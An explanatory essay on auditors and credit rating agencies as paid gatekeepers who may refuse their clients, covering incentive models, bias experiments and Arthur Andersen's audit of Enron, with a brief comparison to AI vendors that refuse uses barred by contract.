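# What auditors and credit rating agencies show about AI vendors expected to refuse their customers

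## Why companies pay someone who may refuse them

An auditor is an accounting firm that checks a company's yearly accounts and publishes an opinion on them. A credit rating agency grades borrowers, mostly companies and governments that sell bonds, by how likely they are to repay. Investors, lenders and regulators rely on both, but the company being audited or rated usually chooses and pays the firm that does it.

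An audit or credit rating is useful to outsiders only if the auditor or agency will sometimes disappoint the company that pays for it. The company is therefore partly buying a promise to refuse it in stated cases. AI vendors now make a similar promise when they tell buyers that their systems will not do certain work. Auditors and rating agencies have been making such promises for much longer, and they have sometimes failed to keep them. The most famous failures were by auditors over the accounts of the energy company Enron and by rating agencies over the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

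### What an auditor can refuse

A company's managers write its accounts, and the auditor tests them. The auditor's staff match a sample of entries against invoices and contracts, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and watch the company count its stock. The auditor then reports whether the accounts present the company's position fairly under the accounting rules. This is usually an unqualified, or "clean", opinion, which gives reasonable assurance but not a guarantee.

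Refusal comes in degrees. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for one named matter, such as goods that the company values above any price it could get for them. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects the accounts as a whole. An auditor that cannot get the records it needs may decline to give any opinion. A going-concern warning is different because the accounts may be accurate, but the auditor doubts the company will survive the coming year. Managers dread this warning because lenders and suppliers who read it may pull back and hasten the company's failure.

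The auditor can also resign. In the United States a listed company must then announce the departure within four business days, disclose recent disagreements over the accounting, and ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's version of events.

Most refusals never appear in a published audit opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, does not accept accounts whose auditor has qualified its opinion over a breach of the accounting rules. So a listed company that learns that its auditor plans to qualify the opinion will normally change its figures. Outsiders then see a clean opinion on corrected accounts, which they cannot tell from one that the auditor conceded after an argument.

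In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the US tax authorities sought an auditor's working papers on a client's taxes. The auditor wanted the papers protected much as a lawyer's are, but the Supreme Court refused. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, reads the decision as requiring total independence from the client and complete fidelity to the public. Unlike a lawyer, an auditor owes its loyalty largely to people other than the client who pays it.

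### What a rating agency can refuse

The SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) defines a rating as an agency's opinion, on a particular date, of how creditworthy a company, security or obligation is. The scale that Standard & Poor's (S&P) made familiar runs from AAA down to D. *The Disclosure Regime of Credit Rating Agencies* (Miglionico, 2019) classes grades from AAA to BBB as "investment grade" and those from BB down as "speculative", or junk in market slang.

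*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020), a think-tank paper that defends the present system, cites S&P's own chart, on which a bond rated AAA, the top grade, can withstand a downturn as bad as the Great Depression. That standard does not specify a default rate. Miglionico stresses that ratings rank borrowers by risk and do not forecast how often a given grade will default. *The credit rating industry* (Cantor and Packer, 1994) found the rankings accurate, but the same grade meant different things at different agencies and in different years. A regulator who writes "AA or better" into a rule ignores those differences.

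A rating agency refuses by giving a lower grade than the issuer wanted, declining to rate at all, or withdrawing an existing rating. The SEC's account mentions all three as responses to an issuer that withholds important information. The agency has few other options because it cannot subpoena documents. It also does not audit the company or look for fraud. Agencies told the SEC that they rely on issuers and other sources, including auditors, for accurate information, so false accounts that get past the auditor are likely to get past the rating agency too.

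### Why the fee is worth paying

Companies pay mainly because outsiders know less than managers do and protect themselves by offering less. Suppose half the companies looking for investors are worth 100 a share, half are worth 60, and nobody outside can tell them apart. Investors will offer about 80 for any of them. The owners of a sound company lose 20 a share, so they would gladly pay a smaller amount for a check that weak companies fail. Once the sound companies have bought the check, investors infer that the others are weak and offer them 60.

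From then on, a pass is worth 40 a share to any company, sound or weak, so weak companies also have reason to want one. But if the auditor passes every company, investors learn nothing from a pass, the price goes back to 80, and companies get nothing for their fee.

A third party's grade can affect bond yields even when investors have other evidence to go on. The best test comes from April 1909, when John Moody published the first letter grades for corporate bonds in a book he sold to investors. No regulator used ratings then, and no issuer paid for them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) compares railroad bonds that Moody graded worse than their market price implied with bonds that got the same grade but had not been priced for a better one. Yields on the first group rose by 14 to 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to the second. At 20 basis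 points, a railroad borrowing a new $10 million would have paid $20,000 more a year.

Moody worked largely from published figures that anyone could have looked up, but the gap between buying and selling prices still narrowed for the bonds he rated, which suggests that less informed traders had caught up a little. Bernstein and colleagues also found that bad grades had little effect on companies with leading investment bankers on their boards, apparently because investors already trusted the bankers and had less use for Moody. The study covers one industry more than a century ago, and Bernstein and colleagues attribute the good effects only to ratings sold to investors. Still, the result is hard to explain unless outsiders valued Moody's judgment for itself.

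Law and investment rules also create demand for audits and ratings. Many companies on the New York Stock Exchange bought audits before they were required to, but since the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, US companies that sell shares to the public have had to file audited accounts. The rules on ratings apply to bond buyers. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. State insurance regulators later tied the capital that insurers must hold to the ratings of their bonds. Under the SEC's rules as they stood in 2003, money market funds could buy only short-term debt in the two highest grades, or unrated debt of similar quality, and a company whose debt didn't qualify had trouble selling it.

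Regulators wanted ratings partly because most people own bonds indirectly. By Mandel's figures, US households and nonprofits directly held less than 7 percent of some $14 trillion in corporate bonds in 2019, with funds, insurers and other institutions holding most of the rest. These institutions use ratings to judge bonds, and so do the customers and regulators who need to judge the institutions. Lenders also write ratings into private contracts that let them demand repayment or cut off credit after a downgrade. When agencies downgraded the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, such consequences limited its ability to borrow the money it needed to repay short-term debt.

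It is difficult to say how much of the demand for credit ratings comes from trust in them and how much from rules that require them. The SEC noted that most money market funds kept to stricter standards than its rule required, which suggests that they relied on the grades. White, in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, leans toward the rules as the explanation. In his view, regulators handed their own safety judgments to a few private firms and gave those firms' opinions the force of law. A company that needs a grade to satisfy a rule may want one whether or not anybody believes it.

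### From selling manuals to charging issuers

Poor's followed Moody into the rating business in 1916, as did Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. All of them sold thick manuals to investors. Under this investor-pays model, the people who relied on the ratings paid for them, usually by subscription. It lasted about sixty years, until the agencies moved to the issuer-pays model, in which the company that issues the bonds pays the agency that rates them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) dates Moody's change to 1970 and S&P's to 1974.

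According to White, an economist at New York University, nobody has definitively established why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. One possible reason is the spread of photocopiers at the time, which may have made it easier for subscribers to share ratings with people who hadn't paid. A grade is only a few letters long, so it is easy to pass on. Bush adds that investors could get some of the information free by watching bond prices. Issuers still have a reason to pay when grades are shared, because they want as many people as possible to see a good one.

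The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 may also help explain why issuers began paying for ratings. It shocked the bond market, and issuers that had been trusted on their names alone now found it worth paying someone to vouch for them. Regulation is another possible cause. Issuers needed a rating if they hoped to sell to banks and insurers, so agencies could charge them for one.

None of these explanations fully fits the dates on its own. The rule for banks was more than thirty years old by 1970, so it can explain why issuers would pay but not why the agencies began to charge them then. Photocopying and the Penn Central shock fit 1970 better, yet S&P kept charging investors for four more years. Costs probably also mattered. Bush reports the agencies' view that subscriptions no longer paid for the staff they needed as markets grew larger and more complicated.

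The switch benefited investors. Issuers shared budgets, forecasts and other private information with the agencies, which can use it in their public grades without publishing the details. The compilers of the old manuals had mostly worked from the same published figures as everyone else.

Issuers' fees soon became the agencies' main source of revenue. According to figures Bush cites, issuers had paid for 99 percent of the ratings outstanding in 2011 from agencies with official US recognition. At the SEC's hearings in 2002, critics complained that agencies sometimes rated companies that had not asked for a rating and then billed them. Most participants, though, thought the conflict of interest created by issuers' fees was manageable, and the agencies pointed out that a single issuer typically supplied less than 1 percent of an agency's revenue. White observes that the model ran for decades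 before it went badly wrong.

### Official status for a few agencies

The SEC first officially recognized credit rating agencies in 1975, in a rule on how much capital US stockbrokers must hold. To calculate its capital, a broker subtracts a percentage, the "haircut", from the market value of the securities it owns. The SEC wanted a smaller haircut for investment-grade bonds, which are generally easier to sell and steadier in price, so it had to decide whose ratings would count. White describes the danger that a bogus agency could offer AAA to any company that paid a suitable fee and threaten the rest with DDD.

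The SEC responded by creating a new category, the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO). It immediately admitted Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and other regulators adopted the list. "Nationally recognized" meant that the market accepted an agency, which was supposed to show that its grades were credible. SEC staff handled admissions by informal letter. White says the SEC never defined its criteria or explained its decisions, and admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years. By the end of 2000, mergers had brought the number back to three.

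White blames the SEC for keeping competitors out. Large investors had little reason to read ratings from an agency without NRSRO status, and issuers had little reason to hire an agency whose ratings large investors did not read. Most participants in the 2002 hearings disagreed that the status itself was a substantial barrier, and some doubted that the market wanted more than two or three agencies. A 2006 law replaced the letters that granted the status with formal registration, and the SEC registered the first ten NRSROs in the year to June 2008.

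### Gatekeepers, and vendors of AI

Legal scholars call auditors and rating agencies gatekeepers. In 1986, Reinier Kraakman used the word for private parties who can stop misconduct by withholding their cooperation, and asked when the law should hold them liable for failing to do so. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, John Coffee used it more narrowly, for firms that stake their reputation when they vouch for a company to investors. A company needs the approval of this second kind of gatekeeper before outsiders will trust it.

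An AI vendor supplies an AI model to a buyer, the firm or government that pays to use it. The buyer sends in documents, questions or instructions, and the model returns summaries, code or analysis, or takes actions on the buyer's systems. The vendor also promises to refuse some uses. It can forbid them in the contract and suspend a buyer who breaks the terms. It can also train the model to decline certain requests, and run filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. Contract terms usually take effect after someone notices a breach, whereas trained refusals and filters act while the buyer is waiting for an answer.

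Kraakman's broad definition of a gatekeeper covers an AI vendor that may refuse its customers, because the vendor can withhold its cooperation. The narrower definition does not, since investors do not ordinarily wait for an AI vendor's approval before they trust its customer. An AI vendor also sells labour, whereas an auditor sells a verdict, so a refusal by the vendor reduces what the customer receives.

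A police force might pay for a model to translate interviews and summarise case files, under terms that rule out identifying people at a demonstration from photographs. If an officer asks for that and the vendor's system declines, the force gets less work done than it wanted and has nothing to show anyone in exchange. A company that receives a qualified audit opinion is unhappy too, but its auditor has still delivered the audit it paid for.

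## When refusing a client pays, and when it does not

A company that dislikes its auditor's answer can hire another auditor. An auditor therefore has reason, before refusing, to weigh what it would lose if the client left against what it would lose if it gave in and the lapse became known.

The client rent, B, is what a gatekeeper earns from keeping a client beyond the cost of serving it. Economists call it a quasi-rent. Let p be the chance that outsiders discover the lapse, and L what the gatekeeper would then lose in clients, fines and damages. A gatekeeper that cares only about money gives in to the client when B is greater than p times L.

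Suppose a gatekeeper gains $50,000 by giving way to a client (B) and loses $1,000,000 if this is discovered (L). If the chance of discovery is 2 percent, the expected loss is $20,000, so giving way leaves the gatekeeper $30,000 better off on average. At 10 percent the expected loss is $100,000, and the gatekeeper does better to refuse. The break-even chance of discovery is 5 percent.

This assumes that the client always leaves after a refusal, but some clients back down rather than announce a dispute with their auditor. If only half would leave, a refusal costs 25 on average and the break-even chance of discovery falls to 2.5 percent. The chance of discovery also depends on how well the client does. Outsiders seldom re-examine the audit of a company that prospers, so a gatekeeper who expects the client to do well has less to fear from a lapse.

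### Why a client is worth keeping

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, explained why auditors earn more than their costs on existing clients even in a competitive trade, which makes B greater than zero. She defined audit quality as the chance that the auditor will both find a breach in the client's accounts and report it. Finding a breach takes skill, and reporting it takes independence, which these extra earnings can weaken.

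The rent comes from the cost of learning a new client's business. Suppose an audit costs 200 a year to carry out, plus 50 in the first year for learning, and the company plans to keep its auditor for six years. After the first year, a rival would have to charge 1,050 over the remaining five years, or 210 a year, to recover the cost of the work and its own learning. The existing auditor can therefore also charge 210 a year, earning 50 more than its costs over those five years.

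Auditors who foresee this compete for new clients by bidding low. An auditor might charge 200 in the first year, when its costs are 250, and break even over the six years. The client then has a hold on the auditor because it can take away the 50 in later profit by changing auditors. Critics of such "low-balling" feared that the first-year loss itself would leave the auditor in the client's debt, but that money is gone whatever the auditor decides later. The hold is weaker if changing auditors is also a burden on the client, whose staff would have to explain the business again.

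DeAngelo used the same rents to argue that, other things being equal, larger audit firms should do better audits. An auditor that gives way to one client risks the rents from all its others. With 21 clients worth 50 each, a firm that gives way to one puts 1,000 at risk, the figure for L used above. A firm with three clients puts only 100 at risk. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, the larger firm faces an expected loss of 100 and refuses, while the smaller one faces an expected loss of 10 and gives way.

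The argument depends on the other clients leaving the exposed firm, which they have reason to do only if investors stop trusting its opinions. A company that wants a lenient auditor might stay. Only a few firms are big enough to audit the largest multinationals, so some of those clients would find it hard to leave. The bond also requires reputable firms to earn more than ordinary ones, which they can't do for long if rivals can easily enter the market.

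Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) studied Britain's largest audit firms and found that the profitability of the Big Four, the four dominant firms, rises with the size and complexity of their clients. Smaller firms are more profitable when they audit small private companies. A Big Four firm may therefore have most to lose from refusing its biggest clients. If one client's rent is 500 and the firm's other clients are worth 1,000, a 10 percent chance of discovery is far too low to make refusing that client profitable.

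### The partner's own sums

Firms act through people, and the partner who signs an audit opinion doesn't bear the firm's gains and losses in the same proportions. In the earlier example, a firm with 1,000 at risk and a client worth 50 should refuse when the chance of discovery is 10 percent. But if the client provides most of one partner's work, losing it might cost her 30 in bonuses and promotion. If she gives in and the lapse is discovered, she loses 200, because she loses her job while her colleagues bear most of the damage to the firm. Her expected loss from giving in is 20, so she gains by doing so even though the firm loses.

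Delay makes this worse. King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, points out that managers can pressure an auditor at once, whereas the penalty for a wrong opinion is uncertain and may come years later. If there is an even chance that the partner will have retired by then and can no longer be penalized, her expected cost drops to 10.

A firm can change this calculation by having a second partner review the opinion. If review doubles the chance that the lapse is discovered, and she pays the same penalty when a colleague finds it, her expected cost rises from 20 to 40 and she does better to refuse. But the reviewer also has a career to protect, and may not want to be known for losing the firm a large account. The firm can also stop tying the first partner's pay to a single client.

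An analyst at a rating agency may have no stake in the client's fees but may hope for a job at the bank whose securities she grades. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010) cites press reports that banks offered agency analysts million-dollar pay packages at the height of the mortgage boom. If a harsh grade lowers her chance of getting a job that pays 400 more by ten percentage points, it costs her 40 in expected pay. The public will mostly blame the agency for a faulty grade, so her own L may be small.

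### Reputation as something to spend

L has so far been a fixed number. For a rating agency, L is mostly the value of its future business, which depends on how much investors trust its grades and on what else it sells. Rating agencies accused of leniency before 2008 replied that they would never have risked their reputations. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests that defence with a formal model.

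In the model, a single agency rates new investments in each period. It gets no fee for a bad grade, because an investment with a bad grade never comes to market. Investors cannot tell whether the agency always reports honestly or does so only when honesty is profitable, and they lose trust in it when an investment with a good grade fails. Mathis and colleagues find that an agency of the second kind would report honestly in every period only if enough of its income came from sources other than rating complex products.

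A simplified version shows why. Suppose an agency is asked each year to rate one complex security, for a fee of 100 that it collects only if the grade is good. Half of these securities are bad, so an honest agency averages 50 a year from them. The agency values income a year away at nine-tenths of income today, which makes its future business worth nine times its yearly income. If it gives a bad security a good grade, it has a 10 percent chance of losing all that business because the security fails. The good grade therefore earns 100 now, at an expected cost of nine-tenths of a year's income. Honesty pays only if the agency earns at least 111 a year. Complex securities provide 50 of that, so at least 61 has to come from elsewhere.

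If the fee for the complex security triples to 300 while other income stays at 61, honest income rises to 211 a year and the expected cost of passing a bad security rises to 190. But the agency can collect 300 by passing it, so it does. The fee has grown faster than the value of the business that dishonesty puts at risk. If bad securities failed often enough to raise the chance of exposure from 10 to 25 percent, income from complex products alone would keep the agency honest.

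An agency's other income serves the same purpose as an auditor's other clients in DeAngelo's argument, and has the same weakness. It restrains the agency only if investors who lose money on a complex product also stop trusting its ordinary bond ratings. The restraint is weaker still for a new product, because the agency has no record in it to protect.

Mathis and colleagues also give examples in which an agency's honesty rises and falls in cycles. While investors are doubtful, the agency turns bad securities away and gives up the fees, because each accurate grade makes its next one more valuable. Once investors trust it, it can sell good grades easily and begins to pass some bad securities. Investors see nothing wrong until one of those securities fails. A long clean record could therefore belong to an honest agency or to one that has only recently begun to pass bad securities.

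Other economists have more faith in reputation. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* presents a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay. Some distortion remains because issuers need not publish the ratings they buy. Cole and Cooley focus instead on regulators' reliance on ratings. The two views may be closer than they look, since an agency caught giving bad ratings loses less if issuers still need its grades to satisfy a rule.

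### Why booms weaken the discipline

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro leave open whether agencies ever inflate grades on purpose. In their model, the agency decides how much to spend on analysts. Any analyst recognises a good investment, but a cheaper analyst mistakes more bad investments for good ones. Investors punish mistakes as harshly as they can, by never trusting the agency again after one default on an investment with a good grade.

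Suppose half of all investments are bad, the agency's analysts wrongly pass a fifth of the bad ones, and a default on any of those ruins the agency. If bad investments default 10 percent of the time, the agency has a 1 percent chance of ruin on each investment it rates. Analysts who made half as many mistakes would cut that to 0.5 percent. If the agency's future business is worth 1,000, the improvement is worth 5 per investment. In a boom, when only 2 percent of bad investments default, the improvement is worth 1. If better analysts cost 3 more per investment, the agency would hire them in ordinary times but not in a boom.

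Booms also weaken a rating agency's incentive to rate carefully by changing its other costs and income. Banks hire analysts away, so good ones cost more. Fees rise, and because the agency earns nothing when it gives a bad grade, careful analysis loses it more income. If the agency expects leaner years to follow, it can earn more by neglecting its reputation now than by protecting it for later. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro find that the effect is weaker when good times tend to last, because future fees are then worth protecting too, and stronger when a boom makes a slump more likely. They find similar results when they add competing agencies.

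In the original calculation, a boom raises B and lowers p. If B rises from 50 to 80 and p falls from 10 to 4 percent, an agency with 1,000 to lose stops refusing.

The history is consistent with this. Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006, and Bar-Isaac and Shapiro cite research that found declining quality in ratings of mortgage securities from 2005 to mid-2007. They also quote an October 2006 internal email in which an S&P employee warned of severe understaffing that didn't show in the revenue or client-service figures. This evidence doesn't rule out honest mistakes in rating a new kind of security, which would also have gone unnoticed while house prices rose.

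### Judgment that bends without a decision

All these models assume that the gatekeeper knows when it is giving way. In *The impossibility of auditor independence* (1997), Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued that auditors often don't know this. They held that an auditor hired and paid by the client, however honest, cannot avoid self-serving bias, the tendency to sincerely reach the conclusion that suits one's own interests.

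If they are right, raising the penalty will do less than the calculation implies. An auditor who has persuaded herself that the accounts are acceptable doesn't fear being caught, because she doesn't think she has done anything wrong. Auditing makes it easy to persuade herself. Accounting rules often allow more than one answer, and she usually has only to accept the client's figure rather than produce her own. She sees the client's managers regularly and the investors hardly ever. She may also give in gradually over several years, in steps too small to feel like giving in.

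*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgments depend on whom they work for, using 139 auditors at a Big Four firm with an average of five years' experience. Each read five invented cases on which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as when to record revenue. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outsider considering an investment in it. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the investor's. The experiment had no real client or fee, and nobody had to defend an answer.

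That is a gap of eight percentage points in one modest sample, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items was not statistically significant. The auditors also had reasons to guard against bias, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after Enron. The bias may be larger when nobody mentions it. But even the company's own auditors rejected its accounting in most cases, though Moore and colleagues had chosen cases that stretched the rules.

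Another experiment tried to separate bias from deliberate flattery. Moore and colleagues put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of an invented company and an agent for each side. The agents first advised their side on the price. Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, with a bonus for coming within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of professors. The agents now gained nothing by favouring their side, but sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents believed their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the panel's.

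How the agents were paid made no significant difference. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the result, and some depended on their principal for further business. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to one side affected the agents' private judgment more than money did. If so, lowering B would leave much of the bias in place. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, too few to detect anything but a large effect of pay. Also, the agents' first task was to take a side, which an auditor is not supposed to do.

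Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore made the argument to a business audience in their 2002 article *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting professor, they expected stricter accounting standards to help little, because a small amount of ambiguity is enough to produce bias. They also thought penalties were the wrong remedy and wanted to remove the incentives that cause the bias.

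### When disclosure makes advice worse

Another common remedy is to disclose the conflict and let people allow for it themselves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can backfire. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title describes the experiment in detail. In it, 147 students played either advisers or estimators and tried to value jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, and earned more the closer they came to the jar's true value.

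Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. For some advisers in this second group, the incentive was printed in large bold type beneath their suggestion. The estimators paired with the rest did not know about the incentive.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden interest in high guesses suggested $20.16, and those whose interest was disclosed suggested $24.16. Disclosure also widened the gap between what advisers suggested and what they privately believed, from $3.32 to more than $7. Cain and colleagues propose that advisers may feel free to exaggerate because the audience has been warned, or may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. The estimators did not discount the advice as much as they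 should have.

Other experiments have found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when the audience could punish bad advice, or when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), who review these studies in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the bad advice in them was plainly a lie. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true answer, and some gave figures outside it. In one study, any adviser who had given bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the audience asked for one.

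Which of these studies applies better to auditing depends on the kind of dispute. An auditor who accepts invented bank balances is much like the advisers caught lying, but one who accepts an optimistic estimate of a factory's value can always defend it as a matter of judgment. The students in the coin-jar study also had no profession to answer to, unlike auditors. In the bond market, everybody who cared to know already knew that issuers paid for their ratings, and investors still bought the AAA securities.

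### Whether colleagues correct the bias

Auditors work in teams, under professional standards, with colleagues who review their judgments. King designed an experiment to test whether ties of this kind could offset self-serving bias. It remains the most direct evidence for the profession's reply. He paired 44 students playing managers with 44 playing auditors. In each round the manager chose how much of an investor's money to steal, from just under half to almost nine-tenths. The auditor chose how far to trust the manager, and more trust meant a cheaper, weaker check. The auditors learned how much their managers had been stealing only after 18 or 19 rounds.

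King then varied whether managers could reassure their auditors and whether auditors belonged to a group. Managers could reassure auditors through a few practice rounds, in which they lost nothing by behaving well, and through messages promising to steal the least. Auditors in a group wore name tags, picked a team name, and knew that the experimenter would name whoever ended with the highest damages.

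| Setting | Auditor trusted the manager | Manager stole the least | Manager stole the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reassurance, no group | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Reassurance only | 68% | 24% | 62% |
| Group only | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| Reassurance and group | 48% | 25% | 51% |

Empty reassurance raised the share of rounds in which auditors trusted their managers from 42 to 68 percent, and managers exploited this by stealing more. Belonging to a group brought the share back down to 48 percent. King concludes that group ties can neutralise the bias and that calling impartial audits impossible is too strong. But managers deserved trust in only 25 percent of rounds, so auditors who had both the reassurance and the group still trusted them too often. The group removed most of the extra trust that reassurance created, but left most of the misplaced trust that was there from the start.

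Earlier research cited by Moore and colleagues is consistent with King's result, finding that auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm. Experience alone seems to help less, since neither age nor years in the job affected the answers of the 139 Big Four auditors.

Review inside a firm can therefore correct some of the bias, provided the reviewers value caution. King's groups did, because they would embarrass whoever had missed the most theft. An audit firm that celebrates partners for winning and keeping large accounts puts its staff under the opposite pressure. A reviewer's objection also has little effect if the partner in charge of the account can overrule it, as partners could at Arthur Andersen.

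## How Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts

Arthur Andersen had a group of specialists, the Professional Standards Group, to advise its audit teams on difficult accounting questions. Carl Bass, a partner in the group, began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999. Enron complained about him, and Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron in March 2001, nine months before Enron went bankrupt.

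Enron began as a pipeline and power company, became a trader of energy contracts, and was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it failed. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the trading business needed large lines of credit, so Enron wanted an investment-grade credit rating. Its managers tried to show rating agencies low debt and steady profits, partly by moving assets and debts into partnerships that Enron left out of its accounts. By October 2000, affiliates left out of the accounts held about $27 billion of the $60 billion in assets that Enron regarded as its own.

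### How Chewco worked

In 1993 Enron formed an investment partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Enron put in $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS put in $250 million in cash. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron did not have to consolidate it, which would have meant adding JEDI's debts and results to its own. Enron reported its share of JEDI's profits and left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet.

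In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership but believed CalPERS would not invest in both that and their existing partnership, JEDI. Enron agreed to buy out CalPERS's stake in JEDI for $383 million. It then needed a new partner, or it would have to include JEDI in its own accounts. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board usually called the Powers report, describes how Enron's finance staff set up a company named Chewco to take CalPERS's place. Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who reported to Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, ran Chewco.

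Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave a vehicle like Chewco off its books only if an independent owner controlled it and independent investors supplied at least 3 percent of its capital at their own risk. Chewco needed about $383 million, so outsiders had to risk about $11.5 million.

Enron could not find any outsiders willing to invest. Barclays Bank lent Chewco $240 million, which Enron guaranteed, and JEDI advanced another $132 million. Kopper invested about $125,000 of the remaining $11.5 million, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through two shell companies. Lawyers drafted the documents so that Barclays could treat this money as a loan while Enron treated it as an outside investment.

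Powers and colleagues say that such documents were not unusual then. But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI provided. Barclays could not lose money it already held, so at most $4.9 million was at risk, or about 1.3 percent of Chewco's capital. Even without the security, Chewco would have fallen just short, because Kopper, who put in $125,000, was an Enron employee.

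Chewco therefore failed the test, so JEDI did too. Enron should have consolidated both from November 1997 but did not correct its accounts until November 2001. The table shows the effect in millions of dollars.

| Year | Profit Enron reported | Profit removed by consolidating Chewco and JEDI | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
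| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

Enron had to remove $405 million from its reported profit for the four years, a reduction of 15 percent. Part of the reduction probably came from fees that Chewco and JEDI had paid to Enron, since payments between two parts of one company cancel out. Enron had charged Chewco $10 million up front for guaranteeing the Barclays loan and counted it all as income at once. In 1998 it also immediately booked $25.7 million for managing JEDI until 2003.

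Andersen charged Enron $80,000 for reviewing Chewco in 1997. In December 2001 Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the firm had known that a large bank supplied the $11.4 million, and had accepted it as equity, but had not known about the cash security. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove this. The security came out of a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco. Andersen's working papers recorded that payment, and its staff had traced the cash to JEDI's records, but Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the staff had found, or should have found, the transfer to Barclays.

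If Berardino was right about Chewco, Andersen failed to find the breach. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality distinguishes failing to find a breach from finding one and not reporting it, so Chewco alone is weak evidence that Andersen gave way to Enron.

### The Raptors

Andersen can't give the same explanation for the Raptors, because it helped design them. Enron had bought stakes in other companies and reported changes in their value as profit or loss. In 2000, four vehicles called the Raptors signed contracts with Enron to cover any losses on many of these stakes. Such a contract, called a hedge, protects a company only if the other party can pay from its own money, but the Raptors' main asset was Enron shares, or rights to them, that Enron had supplied.

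If one of Enron's investments fell by $100 million, Enron would report a matching $100 million gain from a Raptor, although the Raptor could pay only with value that had come from Enron. If Enron's shares also fell, the Raptor might be unable to pay, as happened with two of the four Raptors in late 2000 and early 2001. Powers and colleagues found that the Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax profit that Enron reported for the second half of 2000.

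Andersen billed about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors and gave advice from their creation to their closure. Early in 2001 Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million because the vehicles could not pay. It avoided the charge by giving them rights to more than $800 million of its own shares. Enron's accountants said Andersen had approved how they recorded extra equity in this rescue, but Andersen disputed this. In September 2001 Andersen rejected the entry and made Enron reverse it. The reversal led to a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity.

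Andersen admitted outright to one other mistake, its 1999 decision to accept that Enron could leave out of its accounts a vehicle belonging to LJM1, a partnership that Fastow managed. The vehicle did not meet the 3 percent rule either. In Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001), the firm's head of auditing, C. E. Andrews, described the accounting for an off-balance-sheet partnership as a matter of professional judgment "that turned out to be wrong".

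### What Enron was worth to Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting, or about $1 million a week in total. The Los Angeles Times article *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (2002) compared the audit fee with those of large companies in the Dow Jones industrial index. Only one of the companies that disclosed a fee had paid more, and the average was $9 million. Nine large energy companies paid their auditors an average of $3 million. Enron's accounts were unusually complicated, so some of the difference would have paid for extra work.

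Berardino argued that the money could not have swayed a firm of Andersen's size. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, quoted him calling Andersen "a $10 billion organization" and Enron "a fraction of 1 percent" of its fees. He was right about the proportion, since Enron's $52 million in fees was about half of 1 percent of $10 billion.

Andersen audited Enron from its office in Houston, where Enron had its headquarters. Enron made up a much bigger share of that office's work than of the whole firm's. Bass testified that it was the office's largest engagement, according to Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*. David Duncan had been the partner in charge of the account since 1997.

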